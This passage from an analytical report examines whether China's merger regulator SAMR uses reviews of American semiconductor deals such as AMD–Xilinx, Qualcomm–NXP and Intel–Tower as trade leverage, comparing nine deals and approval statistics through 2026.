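Stan (2026) reports in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* that Nvidia became eligible in April 2026 to ask SAMR to lift its conditions, but that they bind the company until SAMR formally does so. This supports the stricter reading of AMD's six-year term. If SAMR treats AMD the same way, the promise to supply China will continue after January 2028 unless SAMR agrees to end it, whatever US law then allows AMD to sell.

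## Other chip deals in China and the question of leverage

Many American executives and trade associations believe that China uses merger review as leverage, delaying chip mergers, attaching conditions to them or letting them fail in response to US trade and export policy. The AMD case alone can't show whether they are right, because SAMR might have asked for much the same promises if it only wanted to protect Chinese chip buyers.

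### How to recognise leverage

SAMR would be using a merger review as leverage if it held up a deal or asked for more in order to pressure Washington or get around US rules. A demand for continued supply is not enough to show this, because SAMR might fear the combined company's market power or want secure supplies for Chinese industry.

One sign that China is using a merger review as leverage is that the review stalls after a new tariff and revives after a trade truce. Another is a demand unrelated to the merger. Emch reports that a Beijing court, upholding SAMR's conditions on a drug merger in December 2024, held that the agency's competition concerns must arise from the merger itself. Worse results for American deals than for similar deals between other foreign companies would be another sign. Signs of an ordinary review include high market shares, plausible customer complaints, and published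 reasons that fit SAMR's conditions.

### Qualcomm and NXP

Qualcomm, an American maker of smartphone chips, agreed in October 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and contactless payments. Eight competition authorities outside China had approved the $44 billion deal, as Dobush reported in *What the Failure of Qualcomm's NXP Bid Means for the Chip Industry* (2018). SAMR had still not decided when the companies' deadline passed on 25 July 2018. Qualcomm dropped the deal the next day and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

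The timing looked political. That spring the US government had banned ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from buying American components, and in July it put tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods. According to McDermott's *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, public reports suggested that Qualcomm had been close to resolving SAMR's concerns, but the review appeared to run into trouble after the tariff threats of early July.

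AFP's *China dodges blame for Qualcomm-NXP merger demise* (2018) quotes SAMR's statement that Qualcomm's "latest plan cannot resolve competition issues" and reports that SAMR hoped to continue talking. Officials denied any link to the trade dispute. The competition concern was plausible, since the European Commission had also required conditions. Chinese phone makers had reason to worry about a stronger Qualcomm. China had fined the company about $975 million in 2015 over its patent licensing, and the EU had fined it €997 million in 2018 for paying Apple to shut out rival chip makers.

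In December 2018, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Buenos Aires, the White House said that Xi was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm presented it again. Qualcomm declined. Xi's reported openness is harder to reconcile with SAMR's explanation, because the meeting could not have fixed an inadequate remedy. If the White House's account is accurate, the decision was at least partly political. McDermott's lawyers, writing before that meeting, thought it plausible that politics had contributed, but they considered the case an outlier because China had approved several other deals involving American companies.

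### Intel and Tower

Intel agreed in February 2022 to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, for about $5.4 billion. Intel was trying to build a similar business. It extended the deal's deadline while it waited for China's approval, then gave up in August 2023 and paid Tower a $353 million termination fee.

SAMR never published an objection, so nobody outside the review can check its reasons. It would have been hard to object on ordinary competition grounds, because Tower was a small contract manufacturer, Intel had only just entered the business, and together they would still have been far behind TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. But the US had issued its export rule in October 2022, eight months into Intel's wait.

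In April 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by DP Tribune, that SAMR had slowed its reviews of several purchases by American companies, including Intel. According to people close to the process, SAMR demanded as a condition of approving some of these deals that the companies offer in China the products they sold elsewhere. The newspaper described this as an attempt to counter US export controls. SAMR did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

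The demand reported in 2023 went further than the supply promise AMD had made fifteen months earlier. AMD promised to *continue* supplying its CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs, so the promise most naturally covered what Chinese customers could already buy. The 2023 demand covered what customers elsewhere could buy, which would include products that US law had since banned from China. SAMR accepted AMD's clause before those bans, so the clause can't have been a response to them.

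The reported demand is the most direct evidence of leverage, because it had more to do with American law than with any merger. But it comes from unnamed sources, and SAMR's published conditions are milder. *China Merger Control Process Should Remain Navigable Even if Tensions Rise* (Foster and Chan, 2025) reports that they include commitments to sell at "reasonable" prices and in historical volumes, which is closer to what AMD promised.

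### Synopsys and Ansys

Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in January 2024 to buy Ansys, an American maker of engineering simulation software, for $35 billion. The deal fell below China's filing thresholds, but in May 2024 SAMR used its power to order companies to notify smaller deals. Emch reports that SAMR found overlaps in several kinds of design software. It also feared that the combined company would make its strongest programs work less well with rivals' products, much as it had feared with Xilinx's FPGAs.

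In late May 2025, when the review was in its last stage, the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China. SAMR then postponed its approval, according to a Financial Times report that Nenni reposted as *China delays approval of $35bn US chip merger*. One person told the newspaper that the ban had complicated the review, while another blamed the deal's complexity and denied a direct link to the trade war. The US government lifted the ban in early July, and SAMR approved the deal on 14 July, about two weeks later than people involved had expected.

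Foster and Zhu (2025) note in *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* that this approval and another came within days of a trade détente. They see a pattern from Trump's first term, when high-level talks between the two governments tended to get stalled reviews moving.

The delay could also have a less political explanation. SAMR's conditions included a ten-year promise to supply Chinese customers with design software on FRAND terms, which Synopsys could hardly make while American law banned the sales. Even an official who cared only about Chinese customers would have had a reason to wait. The delay shows that US export policy affected the review, but not that SAMR was retaliating.

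### Nine deals compared

SAMR publishes a review's dates only when it issues a decision, so several of the failed deals have no official review dates. The table therefore shows the number of months from signing to SAMR's decision or, if it made none, to the end of the deal.

| Deal | Value | Months | SAMR's conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm–NXP | $44 billion | 21 | No decision | Abandoned, July 2018 |
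| Applied Materials–Kokusai | $3.5 billion | 21 | No decision | Abandoned, March 2021 |
| SK Hynix–Intel's memory business | $9 billion | 14 | Price cap; expand production in China; help a competitor enter the market | Approved, December 2021; completed |
| GlobalWafers–Siltronic | €4.35 billion | 13 | Sell a wafer business; supply China on FRAND terms | Approved, January 2022; failed for lack of German approval |
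| AMD–Xilinx | $35 billion | 15 | No bundling; supply China on FRAND terms; interoperability | Approved, January 2022; completed |
| DuPont–Rogers | $5.2 billion | 12 | No decision | Abandoned, November 2022 |
| MaxLinear–Silicon Motion | $3.8 billion | 15 | Behavioural conditions | Approved, July 2023; MaxLinear then withdrew |
| Intel–Tower | $5.4 billion | 18 | No decision | Abandoned, August 2023 |
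| Synopsys–Ansys | $35 billion | 18 | Sell overlapping businesses; supply China on FRAND terms; no bundling; interoperability | Approved, July 2025; completed |

SAMR did not formally prohibit any of these deals. In four cases, the buyer gave up before SAMR reached a decision. Delay has advantages for a regulator that wants to stop a deal quietly, because it must publish its reasons for a prohibition and the companies can challenge the decision in court.

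All four of those buyers were American, while South Korea's SK Hynix and Taiwan's GlobalWafers got approval. That fits the leverage claim, though two non-American buyers are too few to prove much.

Some of these deals may have failed because China feared American export law, rather than because it wanted to retaliate. Qualcomm, Applied Materials and Intel wanted to buy companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Israel, and American ownership could have made those companies' products easier for Washington to restrict. Nvidia's lawyer described a similar Chinese worry about Mellanox. AMD's purchase gave China much less reason to worry, since Xilinx was already American. But this explanation doesn't fit every deal, since DuPont failed to get approval to buy Rogers, another American company, and MaxLinear got permission to buy a Taiwanese one.

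Governments other than China's can also block a deal by not responding. Ashurst reports that the deal between GlobalWafers and Siltronic failed because the companies could not get German foreign-investment approval by their deadline. SAMR had a conventional concern about that deal, which was that the combined company would have had 55 to 60 percent of the world market for one kind of silicon wafer.

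### The case against leverage

China is a large buyer of chips and the tools for making them, so Chinese customers often have more to lose from a merger than customers elsewhere. A phone maker that depends on Qualcomm, or a chip designer that depends on Synopsys, could have reason to object to a merger even without a trade war.

SAMR also asks for supply commitments in deals that don't involve the US. In November 2025 it approved a lithium joint venture between two Chilean mining companies, Codelco and SQM. According to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026), the companies may not refuse, restrict or delay supplies to Chinese customers, which is nearly the wording of AMD's promise. China had no export-control dispute with Chile, but it depended heavily on Chilean lithium, and SQM was its largest supplier of imported lithium carbonate.

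Chinese companies face conditions too. When Tencent bought the audio platform Ximalaya in 2026, SAMR made the companies promise not to raise prices, lower service levels or force carmakers to take bundles, as ifeng's *腾讯收购喜马拉雅获附条件批准* (2026) reports. Together, the platforms would have held more than half the market.

Most companies never face such demands. One law firm counted about 683 reviews in 2021. Four ended in conditions, after an average of 288 days, and one ended in a prohibition. Gibson Dunn counted 706 reviews in 2025, with 687 unconditional approvals, five conditional approvals and one prohibition. The deals cleared include big American ones, such as Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, which SAMR approved without conditions in 2023 while the American, British and European reviews dragged on. Foster and Zhu found in September 2025 that China was approving several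 important cross-border deals despite its dispute with the US.

### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

Few of those reviews resemble AMD's. Gibson Dunn reports that SAMR handled close to 86 percent of the 2025 cases under its simplified procedure, which is mostly for companies with small market shares. If five of 700 reviews in a year were large American chip deals, SAMR could hold up all five for political reasons and still approve 99.3 percent of the year's cases without conditions.

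The count of prohibitions also leaves out deals that companies withdraw. Companies withdrew nine filings in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with four conditional approvals and one prohibition, according to JD Supra's *China Monthly Antitrust Update* (2025). Companies withdraw for many reasons, including trouble with financing, but withdrawals can also include deals abandoned while waiting for SAMR's decision.

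Comparing large chip deals with each other is more useful. None of the nine in the table got unconditional approval, but this sample overstates the risk because most of these deals drew attention because they ran into trouble. In August 2021, five months before its decision on AMD, SAMR cleared Analog Devices' $21 billion purchase of another American chip maker, Maxim, without conditions.

Emch calculates that around 80 percent of China's conditional approvals and prohibitions have involved only foreign companies. Such deals made up 37 percent of SAMR's reviews in 2022. If that share is typical, a deal between foreign companies has been about seven times as likely to be blocked or approved with conditions as one with a Chinese party. But global deals tend to be bigger, and in about 90 percent of those decisions the companies had market shares above 35 percent. The foreign companies also include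 Japanese airlines and Chilean miners, so the figure can't show that SAMR singles out American ones.

The lawyers who emphasise how many deals get through also acknowledge that politics matters. Foster and Chan write that China tried to slow all American deals at the start of Trump's first term, and later targeted only the most sensitive and prominent ones. They also note that SAMR approved Broadcom's purchase of the software company VMware shortly after Xi met Joe Biden in November 2023. Their advice is reassuring because most clients have ordinary deals, so it offers less comfort to a company buying a large chip maker.

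### The record up to late 2026

SAMR finished 298 reviews in the first half of 2026 and approved 283 deals without conditions, according to China News Service's *上半年中国官方无条件批准经营者集中案件283件* (2026). The other 15 made up 5 percent of the total, up from 2.7 percent in 2025. The figures don't separate conditional approvals, prohibitions and withdrawals, so the rise may not mean SAMR has become stricter.

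Qualcomm is again in dispute with SAMR. In June 2025 it completed its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate, for about a quarter of the price it had offered in 2023. In October 2025 SAMR opened an inquiry into whether Qualcomm had broken the law by closing the deal without notifying the regulator. Slaughter and May's *A look back at the Year of the Snake*, published in February 2026, groups this inquiry with those into Nvidia, Google and DuPont. All four are large American companies. SAMR had disclosed little about most of the cases and had suspended the DuPont investigation without explaining why.

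In November 2025 the White House announced that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade deal. If China agreed, it was willing to bargain with competition cases, whatever their original merits. Yet SAMR had still not announced a final finding on Nvidia more than a year later.

The most recent large chip deal reviewed in China was Skyworks' purchase of Qorvo. The two American companies compete directly in radio chips for smartphones, so SAMR had ordinary reasons to look closely. The Capitol Forum's *Skyworks/Qorvo* (2025) reported that lawyers and industry experts expected a rigorous Chinese investigation. In August 2026, China and South Korea were the only authorities still reviewing the deal, according to MLex's *Skyworks clears US antitrust review for Qorvo deal* (2026). The companies had planned to close the deal in early 2027 but completed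 it by 6 October 2026, less than a year after announcing it. Semiconductor Today's *Skyworks completes combination with Qorvo* mentions no Chinese conditions.

### AMD's place in the pattern

AMD's review most resembles those of SK Hynix and GlobalWafers. SAMR approved all three deals within about a month of each other, 13 to 15 months after signing, and attached conditions to protect Chinese customers. The buyers were American, South Korean and Taiwanese, so there is little sign that SAMR treated AMD worse because it was American. Xilinx's share of more than half the FPGA market also gave SAMR a conventional reason to examine the deal closely. Under guidelines it issued in December 2025, SAMR presumes harm when a merging company's market share is above 50 percent, even if the companies don't compete.

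Chinese state media still linked the decision to the dispute with Washington. Global Times cited observers who contrasted China's "fair and transparent" handling of American chip companies with US moves against Chinese ones. Approving the deal supported that argument better than refusing it would have. Despite the delay and conditions, AMD got its decision before the October 2022 export rule. Intel was still waiting for a decision on its own deal when the rule was issued, and never got one.
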